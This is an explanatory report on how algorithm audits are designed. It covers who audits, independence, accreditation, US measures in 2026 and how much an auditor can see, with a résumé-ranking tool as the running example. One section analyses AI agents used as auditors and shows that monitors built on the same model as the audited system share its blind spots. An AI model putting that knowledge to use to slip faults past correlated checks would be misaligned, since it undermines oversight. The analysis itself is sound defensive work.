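# Designing an Algorithm Audit: How the Auditor, the Audited Party and the Metric Shape the Result

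## What an algorithm audit is and who takes part

An algorithm audit tests an automated system against a stated expectation in order to hold someone accountable for the result. The system may rank job applicants, set prices, choose which videos a teenager sees or predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Regulators, consultancies, academics, newspapers, campaign groups and the companies themselves run audits, but they do not all use the term in the same way.

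Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an assessment with four features. It is independent, in the limited sense that the people doing it are separate from the team that engineered the system, though they may work for the same company. It has a specific, named target. It compares that target with stated expectations. Its purpose is accountability, meaning that the result should play some part in a consequential judgement about the technology. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of DNA-analysis software, adopts the same definition. The expectation is the audit's criterion, for instance a legal rule or a claim in the seller's brochure. The metric is the quantity or graded judgement used to determine how far the system meets that criterion.

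Other authors define an audit differently. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes it as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output, which excludes reading its code or interviewing its developers. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, starts from the people affected and the harm to their rights and interests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires formal access to the system, which excludes tests that journalists or campaigners run from outside. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, agree that such tests are not conventionally considered audits, but credit outsiders with some of the most striking findings of harm. The rest of this report uses "audit" in the broader sense that includes tests by outsiders.

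### Benchmarks, impact assessments and financial audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score, but the score alone comes with no stated expectation and nobody who must answer for it. Birhane and colleagues' survey therefore excluded studies of fairness or performance in the abstract and studies of hypothetical models that researchers had trained themselves. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes that accountability needs a reason and a goal for the assessment as well as a method.

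An audit can still use benchmark data. For the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru assembled face photographs balanced by gender and skin type, which on their own amount to a benchmark. They then ran the photographs through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and published the error rates. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) cites the figures for Face++, which misclassified the gender of 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. The study was an audit because it named the companies and held their products to the expectation that a product should work about equally well for everyone.

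An impact assessment is a broader study of what a system might do to people. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes its usual form as a risk assessment that the system's creators or buyers carry out before launch. Lam and colleagues add that an audit has to end in a determination that other people can act on, such as pass or fail, while an assessment can end in a ranked list of risks. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), however, makes risk assessment one part of the audit process. That is a sensible workflow, since somebody has to decide which risks to test for, but a list of risks does not show whether any of them has occurred.

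Algorithm audits are less standardised than financial audits, have less oversight and are often narrower. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that financial auditors check accounts against accepted accounting standards and that, in the United States, a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the auditors. Lam and colleagues found no consensus on how to perform an algorithm audit and no official certification bodies. Two years later, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) were still recommending that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" for companies that build the most capable AI systems. A financial audit aims to be comprehensive, whereas many algorithm audits test one hypothesis, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that finding no gender discrimination is not evidence about other kinds of discrimination.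 Brundage and colleagues want audits closer to the financial model, in which outside auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and examine the whole organisation, including its security practices and the systems it runs only internally.

### From paired testers to fake accounts

The term "audit" comes from both accounting and the audit study of social science. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces audit studies to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s. Civil rights had no statutory protection yet, so these groups worked with researchers to collect facts about discrimination and used them to persuade. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large in-person tests in which two people of different race, with similar incomes and the same script, asked about the same kind of home. *Making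 Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on average, the Black testers were rejected more often and were quoted higher rents. Because the researchers had made the paired testers as alike as they could in every other respect, they could attribute the difference to race, although small differences in manner between testers remained a weakness.

Written applications removed that weakness. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious résumés each, and those with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks. (Vecchione and colleagues report this as Black applicants being 50% less likely to hear back, but the correct figure is about a third, because 1 divided by 1.5 is 0.67.) Such experiments deceive the employer, but *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023)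 notes that American courts have accepted them as legal.

The method adapted easily to online systems. A sock-puppet account, which the auditor runs to imitate a user, replaces the fictitious résumé. The earliest study in Bandy's review, from 2012, used such accounts to look for price discrimination. By 2018, researchers were examining the résumé search engines of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, where men ranked higher than women with equivalent features.

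Paired tests were experiments, while many algorithm audits are only observational, and the community groups that once helped run the tests are mostly no longer involved. Algorithm audits can still share a limit of paired tests, which often stopped at the callback. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. An audit that covers only how software ranks résumés would also miss discrimination at later stages.

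### The people around one hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that reads résumés and ranks applicants. Five hundred people apply for twenty jobs, a recruiter reads the top fifty applications, and the person ranked 180th gets a rejection email. The software company is the vendor and the chain is the deployer. The applicants are the affected people, though none of them chose the tool or ever sees it. Anyone with an interest in the tool or its audit is a stakeholder, and each stakeholder would ask a different question about the tool.

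| Who asks | The question |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Does the ranking do what our sales material claims, and could we defend it in court? |
| Employer | Do the people at the top turn out to be good at the job, and are we liable if the ranking is biased? |
| Rejected applicant | Why did I come 180th, and would another name or an unbroken career have moved me up? |
| Regulator | Does the tool favour some groups by more than the law allows? |
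| Journalist | Is something going on here that the public would object to and neither company has disclosed? |
| Whoever pays for the audit | Will the result serve the purpose I am paying for, such as a sale, a legal defence or a reform? |
| Whoever reads the audit | What exactly did the auditor test, and can I rely on it for my own decision? |

No single test answers all of these questions, because each requires different data. The employer's question requires records of how past hires performed. The applicant's question requires a second résumé that differs from the first in one detail, and the regulator's question requires the race, sex or age of everyone who applied.

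Pymetrics sold a screening service in which applicants play psychometric games and software looks for people who play like the client's best employees. The computer scientist Christo Wilson and his lab audited it with access to source code, documentation and internal data. Among other things, they checked whether the company's own bias tests correctly applied the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for comparing groups' pass rates. The system passed. But as Geiger and colleagues recount, the auditors assumed that the games measure fitness for a job, although whether they do is what an employer or a rejected applicant would most want to know. They also did not test combined groups, such as Black women. Pymetrics, which had helped to fund and scope the work, then advertised itself as independently audited. A human resources manager who read that could easily think the audit had checked whether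 the games were valid.

When companies choose an audit's questions, they give the least attention to affected people who are not customers. Raji and colleagues observe that internal audits tend to address the concerns of regulators and customers, mainly to reduce liability. They give the example of policing software, whose makers consider the officers who use it before the residents it affects. A legal mandate does not guarantee that an audit will be broader. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites research on New York City's law on hiring tools, under which an audit can meet every requirement and still assess bias incompletely.

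### Four ways to sort audits

The most common way to classify audits is by the auditor's relation to the audited party (the organisation whose system or conduct is being examined), but sources use the terms inconsistently. In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to examine its human rights impact in Myanmar. For Raji and colleagues, this is a third-party audit. Under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), it is a second-party audit because the auditor had a contract with the company. Birhane and colleagues would call the auditor internal, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* would call it external. From here on, this report calls an audit first-party if an organisation audits itself, second-party if the auditor is a contractor or contractual partner, and third-party if the auditor has no contract with the audited party.

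Even with the terms settled, the same label covers a regulator who can demand records and a reporter who has only a browser, so it doesn't indicate how much access to data an auditor has. *Access Denied* (2025) finds relatively few successful third-party audits and treats access to data as the problem to solve.

Classifying audits by method fills part of that gap. Bandy reviewed 62 academic audits and, using categories from Christian Sandvig and colleagues, found 30 that collected outputs directly through automated queries, 16 that recruited real users, 12 that used sock puppets and 4 that read the code. Three used "carrier puppets", whose activity can affect real users. The total exceeds 62 because some studies combined methods. Bandy called code auditing under-explored and Twitter under-examined; *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) addresses both. A list from the Ada Lovelace Institute also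 includes user surveys. However, the method alone does not show what the auditor was looking for, since automated queries can be used equally well to study racial bias or news sources.

Bandy's main classification is therefore by the harm sought.

| Harm | What the algorithm does | Audits | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Presents media in a way that obscures an underlying reality | 29 | Three sources supplied 45% of "Trending Stories" in Apple News |
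| Discrimination | Treats or affects people differently by race, age, gender, location, class or a combination | 21 | Men ranked above equivalent women on three job sites |
| Misjudgement | Makes wrong predictions or classifications | 7 | Google correctly inferred the age of 17% of logged-out women and 6% of men |
| Exploitation | Misuses other people's content or sensitive personal information | 5 | Browsing about substance abuse changed the ads Google showed, but not the traits listed in its ad settings |

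These counts reflect what academics chose to study, so they are weak evidence of how common each harm is. Thirty of the 62 audits concerned Google. The review covered only academic papers in English, so it excluded the best-known audit of its period, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) later classified 176 audits of online platforms by the same four harms. They found that the imbalances had persisted or grown, and that the audits focused heavily on the United States and the English language.

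The categories also overlap. A hiring tool that misreads foreign diplomas, for example, both misjudges and discriminates. Bandy filed each study under its main concern. In a first trial, two coders agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they reached full agreement on a second sample after revising the scheme. None of the categories covers whether anyone should use software to rank applicants at all.

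The fourth classification is by the form of the question. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) divides audits from outside into two families: "Bobby" audits, which check a fixed rule, like a constable looking for badly parked cars, and "Sherlock" audits, which explore an open question, like a detective.

Their example is a flight-search site that claims to sort flights by price. Formally, if flight *i* is listed above flight *j*, then cost(*i*) ≤ cost(*j*). The auditor sends searches and looks for a pair of flights that breaks this rule. One such pair proves a violation, but finding none proves much less, because nobody can try every possible search. If a share *p* of searches breaks the rule, the chance that *N* random searches all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 1% and *N* = 300, that is about 5%. So 300 searches without a violation make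 a violation rate above 1% unlikely, but they don't rule out a lower one.

Now suppose the site says only that it sorts by "relevance". With no stated rule to check, the auditor has to collect many rankings, build a model that imitates them (a surrogate) and study it to see what determines the order. The auditor might discover that the site favours one airline, as American Airlines' reservation system SABRE once did by pushing competitors' flights onto the second page. This takes more queries and more judgement than checking a fixed rule, and the site can always reply that the surrogate is wrong. Writing mainly about French law, Le Merrer and colleagues expect fixed-rule findings to carry more weight in court. They add that fixed-rule audits often rely on real data, such as résumés found online, which a judge may rule that the auditor had no right to use. Fixed-rule audits seem less dependent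 on real data than they suggest, since an auditor can also use invented résumés, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did.

This division leaves out where the rule comes from. "Changing only the name must not change the rank" and "women's pass rate must be at least 80% of men's" are both easy to check, but a tool can satisfy one and fail the other. A tool that passes can also still face objections. Two years after Gender Shades, a follow-up found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems it had tested. Geiger and colleagues describe critics who were not reassured because they were concerned about police surveillance, which more accurate face recognition makes more effective.

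### The order of choices

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: discovering the harm, identifying the standard, analysing performance and communicating the result. Somebody commissioning an audit of the supermarket's tool has to make some decisions before the first stage, and the full sequence is roughly as follows.

1. Decide what the audit is for and who will act on it. A chain that is thinking of dropping the tool needs different evidence from an applicant preparing a legal claim.
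2. Choose the auditor, whose independence and source of payment affect everything later.
3. Fix the target and the access. The target may be the ranking software alone, or the software together with the recruiter who reads only the top fifty. Access may stop at résumés in and ranks out, or extend to code and hiring records.
4. Name the affected people and the criterion that stands for their interests.
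5. Choose the metric and a baseline for comparison before seeing any results. Bandy warns that an auditor can almost always find some metric that suggests unfairness, and a company some metric that suggests the opposite.
6. Run the test, and report it to people who can do something about it.

Outsiders often start in the middle of this list, with a complaint from someone who was harmed, and then look for a system they can access. Insiders may have to return to an earlier step. For example, if the auditor learns at the fifth step that the supermarket never recorded how its new staff performed, no metric will show whether the ranking picks good workers. The parties then have to go back to the third step and negotiate for other data or a narrower question.

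## Choosing the auditor

A supermarket chain that wants an audit of its résumé-ranking tool could ask its own data team, pay a consultancy or work with a university lab. It may also have no say, because a regulator, a newspaper or a campaign group can start an audit on its own initiative. The choice of auditor affects what the auditor can see and how freely it can report a bad result.

### Six kinds of auditor

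| Auditor | Access | Incentives | Skills | Legal exposure | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Code, data and staff | Keep the product and their jobs | Know the system well | Retaliation by the employer | Harm to people who are not customers |
| Paid firm | Whatever the contract grants | Keep the client | Technical testing or control checks, seldom both | Non-disclosure terms | Anything outside the agreed scope |
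| Regulator or public audit office | Records it can demand by law | Fulfil its mandate | Law and procedure, often few engineers | Low | Harms outside its mandate |
| Academic | Mostly outputs, sometimes data by agreement | Publish something new | Research methods | Cease-and-desist letters, anti-hacking law | Routine checks with no novelty |
| Journalist | Outputs, documents and sources | Break a story | Finding people and records | As for academics, plus libel | Systems that nobody notices |
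| Civil society group | Outputs and accounts from people harmed | Advance its cause | Knowledge of the harm, often few engineers | Subpoenas and legal threats | Harm to people it has no contact with |

The most detailed figures on how auditors work come from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field. The researchers listed 438 people and 189 organisations that carry out audits or do closely related work, interviewed leading practitioners, and sent a questionnaire to contacts at every listed organisation. They received 152 replies, 90 of them from the United States. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, including 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so comparisons between those groups are based on few people.

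In-house (first-party) teams have the best access. No first-party auditor in the survey lacked necessary data or technical access, while 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. An in-house team can also stop a harmful tool early, as when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But employers can overrule their own auditors. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Several of the practitioners interviewed also described companies that preferred not to look for problems because their lawyers believed ignorance would protect the company in court.

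Firms that sell algorithm audits range from algorithm specialists to cybersecurity assessors and large accounting firms. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that standardisation, subcontracting and tight timelines at traditional audit firms could dilute the methods researchers have developed. They based this forecast on new British and European platform laws, the firms' advertised services and the firms' submissions to public consultations.

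Regulators can demand records, but they can still measure the wrong thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition products for years without comparing demographic groups. After the Gender Shades study, it made the comparison and found that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Regulators are also short of staff. A 2022 bill in Congress would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts for work on algorithms. Public audit offices, which examine government bodies, can usually see an agency's records but may have no right to inspect the private vendor that supplies its software.

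Academics, journalists and civil society groups choose their own questions, but they work mostly from outside the companies they audit and at legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers ads, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. A journalist whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said the biggest barrier was probably legal, because collecting data automatically often breaches a website's terms of service and so may violate the US anti-hacking law. One federal court has ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate that law, but the journalist still felt threatened by the law. The journalist also gives the audited company all the data and code behind a story, because the company has a strong incentive to look for mistakes and correcting them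 makes the story stronger.

Outside auditors also depend on somebody noticing a harm. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city hotlines about street conditions. The supermarket's rejected applicants may not know they have anything to complain about, because nobody told them that software had ranked them.

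Across all kinds of auditors in the survey, about 77% assessed accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, but only about half assessed whether people could report harm or appeal. Just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. About 65% said they examined combined groups, such as Black women, but the researchers could not verify this because so few auditors shared their work. Of the 43 auditors they asked, seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that the audited parties did not implement.

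The survey also found that 95% of its 152 respondents wanted the law to require audits. The paper at one point attributes this agreement to auditors, but most of the respondents had never taken part in an audit. The figure also needs care because all of them came from a field that such a law would enlarge.

### Why "second-party" and "third-party" cause confusion

Costanza-Chock and colleagues distinguish second-party from third-party audits as the previous section did, by whether the auditor has a contract with the audited party. Raji and colleagues follow an older convention, in which a second-party audit is one where a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that a supplier is keeping to its contract. Under that convention, a third-party auditor is an outside body engaged specifically to carry out the audit, and the audited party may well pay for the work. The two papers appeared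 in the same year, and Deborah Raji is an author of both.

In the supermarket example, the two definitions can give the same audit different labels. Suppose the vendor hires a consultancy to audit its ranking tool. Raji and colleagues would call this a third-party audit, and Costanza-Chock and colleagues would call it a second-party one. If the supermarket hires the consultancy instead, the audit is second-party for Raji and colleagues and arguably third-party for Costanza-Chock and colleagues, since the consultancy has no contract with the vendor. A reader who sees "third-party audit" on a vendor's website therefore has to ask who hired the auditor.

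### Five tests of independence

Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to know. The evidence for them comes mainly from other industries, which Raji and colleagues reviewed.

1. Who selected the auditor? Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one, which pushes inspectors to compete on leniency.
2. Who pays, and what else do they buy? Emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the standard.
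3. Who set the scope? A study of labour monitoring by the accounting firm PwC found that its audits omitted major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance.
4. Who can end the contract, and what happens to the findings if they do? A company that can cancel halfway through without explanation can stop an auditor from ever writing up a bad result.
5. Who controls publication? Non-disclosure terms, or a right to approve the report, allow the audited party to release only the good news.

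An auditor can fail some of these tests and still do useful work. Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors must follow set standards and answer to a public oversight body. The danger is greatest when an auditor fails several tests at once. Raji and colleagues warn that if the audited party selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards, a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one. Passing every test doesn't guarantee a good audit, since even an entirely independent reporter may have seen only a small sample of outputs.

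### Two audits of hiring software

HireVue sells software for interviewing and assessing job candidates. It commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered just one of HireVue's assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. Such an audit can find risks through documents and interviews, but not a bias that appears only when somebody runs the model.

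HireVue also failed the publication test. It announced the result through its own public relations channels and required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused it of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings. In an interview with Costanza-Chock and colleagues about auditing in general, O'Neil said she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her. She also worried that companies that use narrow audits to game the process could fool auditors with good technical skills.

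Wilson's team, which had the source code, went much deeper in its audit of pymetrics. Among other tests, the team ran the software on deliberately biased data. It presented its full method and results at a peer-reviewed conference. But the team scoped the work jointly with pymetrics, an approach it called a "cooperative audit", and Raji and colleagues say this compromised its independence. They add that the contract restricted how widely the auditors could share some results. Many members of the same research community signed an open letter criticising pymetrics for marketing the study as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", when the company had paid for it and several of its employees were co-authors.

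Audits like this are often criticised for neglecting combined groups, and Pymetrics' executives have responded to that criticism. Speaking generally to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, its chief executive, Frida Polli, said that adjusting an algorithm for combined groups might break US law on treating people differently. Its chief science officer, Alex Vaughan, said that very small groups cause sample-size problems and that clients have no legal duty to assess them. The sample-size problem is serious, because an employer may have only a few applicants in a given group. Polli's legal argument is a weaker defence of the audit, because an auditor can measure a disparity without adjusting the algorithm.

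Both companies chose and paid their auditors and influenced the scope, yet the audits differed greatly in depth and openness. Checking only whether the auditors were independent would not reveal that difference. Still, the findings could have been different if an employer had hired either auditor, because it would have had good reason to ask about job performance.

### Remedies and their costs

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes. In six of the ten third-party schemes, the audited party chose and paid the auditor. All six required the auditor to be accredited, meaning that an official or professional body had recognised it as competent.

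Accreditation gives auditors a reason to work carefully, because they can lose it. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw it from a food auditor that certifies a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness. Training, which usually comes with accreditation, also seems to help. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent. Brundage and colleagues recommend tiered certification for auditors of the most advanced AI companies, with meaningful penalties for poor work.

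Yet in the survey of the audit field, 75 of the 152 respondents ranked accreditation last among 13 possible regulatory priorities. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend considering it, but they warn that it could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. Compulsory licensing is a stricter measure, and several studies of accountants and one of dentists found that tougher licensing requirements did not improve quality. One way to limit the damage would be to require accreditation only for audits that the law mandates, leaving everyone else free to test and publish.

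A more direct solution is for a regulator or another outside body to assign the auditor. This removes the reward for leniency that corrupts car inspections, because the audited party can no longer take its business elsewhere. But the assigning body needs to know which auditors understand which systems. A cybersecurity firm, for example, may be a poor choice to judge whether a psychometric game predicts job performance. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder version: standard terms of engagement that make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor.

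With pooled fees, audited companies or the government pay into a common fund, and the fund pays the auditors. The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which auditors paid from a common pool reported more accurately than those paid by the firms they inspected. The trial also assigned auditors at random and re-checked some of their readings, so it does not show the effect of the pooled fee alone. Someone also has to set the fees. If they are flat and nobody re-checks the work, an auditor can earn the same for doing less.

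Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions. The periods make it harder for a company to reward a friendly auditor with a job, but they also shrink an already small pool of experts. The closest evidence, which concerns familiarity in general, comes from an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits. It found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Making auditors rotate between clients, the obvious response, has had mixed results because departing auditors take their knowledge of the client's systems with them. A newcomer could need a long time just to understand how a large platform's advertising data fit together.

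The supermarket's cheapest improvements are probably changes to the contract. The contract can set instalments that do not depend on the result, let the auditor publish without the supermarket's approval, and require a public explanation if either side ends the work early. The auditor would still have an interest in being hired again.

### What US measures required in 2026

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems function as the designers intended. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super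 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

The designers' intention is a narrow criterion, because a résumé-ranking tool can do exactly what its designers wanted and still disadvantage people with gaps in their careers. The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Another assessor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market has to protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both writers work for firms that sell assessments and could gain from stricter entry rules, but their warning fits what happened when car owners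 chose their own inspectors.

Eight months before the accord, Brundage and colleagues had proposed a scale that would make such differences visible. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems.
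- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require the auditor to take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level was technically or organisationally feasible when they wrote.

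A company that announced an "AAL-1 audit" would tell its customers much more than one that announced an "independent audit". But the scale measures assurance about safety and security and was designed for AI developers, so an employer could not apply it unchanged to a hiring tool. Several co-authors also work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would have a stake in a larger audit market.

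The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June that has not become law, groups independent verification of frontier AI with transparency and whistleblower protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys a wider set of state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes. It cautions that it is still notoriously hard for assessors to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, a problem that rules on independence cannot solve.

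### AI systems as auditors

The auditor may be an AI system. Companies have begun to use AI agents, which plan and act with limited supervision, to check every record continuously, whereas human auditors would check a sample. However, if the agent runs on the same underlying model as the system it audits, both are likely to miss the same faults. Suppose the supermarket's tool uses a language model that misreads foreign diplomas. An AI auditor built on that model may make the same mistake and conclude that the ranking is fine.

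Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard piece of probability to describe the cost. Let *pA* be the share of faults that the tool's own checks miss, *pB* the share that the auditor misses, and *ρ* the correlation between the two. The share that both miss is then

*pA·pB* + *ρ*√(*pA*(1 − *pA*)·*pB*(1 − *pB*)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If both miss 10% of faults, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. The table shows the results for 1,000 faults, of which the tool's own checks miss 100.

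| Correlation *ρ* | Faults that both miss | Faults the auditor catches out of those 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (1%) | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 (2.8%) | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 (5.5%) | 45 |
| 1 | 100 (10%) | 0 |

The auditor's own miss rate is 10% in every row, so testing it separately would not reveal the problem.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. If each pair of auditors has correlation *ρ*, then *n* auditors provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At *ρ* = 0.5, any number of auditors is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Using models from different vendors only partly solves this. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the correlation in an audit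 could be higher or lower.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the overall grade, so an audit by a regulator's appointee would still score 0 if the auditor used the audited system's own model and relied on that system's account of itself.

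Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well different arrangements might catch the hardest type of fault. An outside firm that used the audited system's model would find and report 8.9% of the faults that the system had missed. An in-house team with a different model and better-protected records would report 51.6%. These percentages depend on assumed values, including a 60% chance that an in-house team reports what it finds, so they are not forecasts, but they show how an external auditor could be less useful than an internal one. The calculation also reveals a weakness in the grading. The in-house team gets an overall grade of 1, yet it outperforms an arrangement that scores 2 on all three scales, which would report 45.8%, so buyers should look at the three grades separately.

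Using a different model does not remove all correlation, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. In a classic software experiment, 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. A simple script can avoid the shared-model problem for some questions. It could, for example, change only the name on each résumé and compare the ranks, and anyone could rerun it. But a script will find only the faults somebody thought to test for, so an AI auditor remains useful for suggesting where else to look.

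Ghanem and Al-Bander would leave the final opinion to a named person with the authority to withhold approval. They also ask auditors who have measured their false alarm and detection rates to publish the two together, since an AI system that flags every résumé as a problem would have a perfect detection rate.

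## Agreeing what is examined and what the auditor may see

Once the supermarket chain has an auditor, they must agree on what the auditor will examine. The vendor holds the ranking software's code and training data. The chain holds the applicants' records, the settings it chose and the results of past hiring, and it employs the recruiter who reads the top fifty applications. An auditor with access to only one company can answer only some of the questions people have about the tool.

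### Where to draw the boundary

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents, selected from 4,259, on audits that go beyond the model, the trained component that turns an input into a score. The review found three places where such audits look for faults. Some audits examine the links between parts of one system, for example by checking whether a data transfer garbles patient records before a diagnostic model receives them. Others examine how a system fits its surroundings, such as how doctors use its advice. The broadest audits follow one AI system's output into another.

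For the supermarket's tool, the choices would look like this:

| Boundary | What the auditor examines | What the auditor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Ranks for clean test résumés | Files that the upload form garbles, and everything the recruiter does |
| All parts of the tool | Also the upload form, file conversion and results screen | Whether the recruiter follows the ranking |
| Tool and workplace | Also the recruiter, the cut-off at fifty and any appeal process | Faults in components bought from other companies |
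| Connected systems | Also, say, a language model that summarises résumés before the tool ranks them | Less than the others, but the audit needs the consent of more companies |

Suppose 250 women and 250 men apply, and the tool puts 25 of each in the top fifty. An audit of the tool would find no difference between the two groups. If the recruiter then hires 14 men and 6 women, 5.6% of the men who applied get a job but only 2.4% of the women. An auditor who examined only the ranking would miss this gap, although the gap alone doesn't prove that the recruiter discriminated.

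Auditors sometimes describe a narrow test as a broad one. Davis and colleagues cite a study that claimed to audit systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only the models' performance, such as the share of cancers they caught. They also cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Even among the 58 documents, only 6.9% assessed oversight, meaning who has the authority to overrule the system and whether they use it.

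A wide boundary is hard to achieve if the other companies involved have no duty to help. Only about a quarter of the documents mentioned any involvement of outside vendors, and the suppliers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them rarely worked together to trace faults from one to the other. In an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, dependence on partners for data and models limited what anyone could check. The supermarket could avoid this problem by writing audit rights into its contract when it buys the tool.

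Two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one, so the review can't show which audit boundary would reveal the most faults. Its clearest evidence that boundaries matter is the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The causes included an inadequately reviewed update to the control software and pilots' lack of training in countering its errors. A test of the software alone would not have covered the training.

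### Cooperation, compulsion and resistance

A cooperative company can offer code, records and conversations with engineers, but it can also steer the audit. The pymetrics audit covered a single product, partly because of obstacles to access, and the auditors wrote that defining what the audit excluded was as important as defining what it covered. A company compelled by law has to supply what the law requires, but it can interpret the request narrowly or respond slowly. If a company resists, the auditor may have only what ordinary users see, and the company may block even that.

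A company can cooperate on some things and resist on others. X, formerly Twitter, voluntarily published much of the code that recommends posts, but in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches of EU law, including one over researchers' access to data. An auditor who expects resistance should have a fallback method that doesn't need the company's permission, and may want to collect outputs before announcing the audit, in case the company changes the system.

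### Five ways to test a system

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video platform shows teenagers more videos about extreme dieting than it shows adults.

In a code review, the auditor starts from the decision being examined, here the choice of the next video, and traces it back through the code to the data and settings that influence it. The auditor records every point where this depends on something the company has not supplied.

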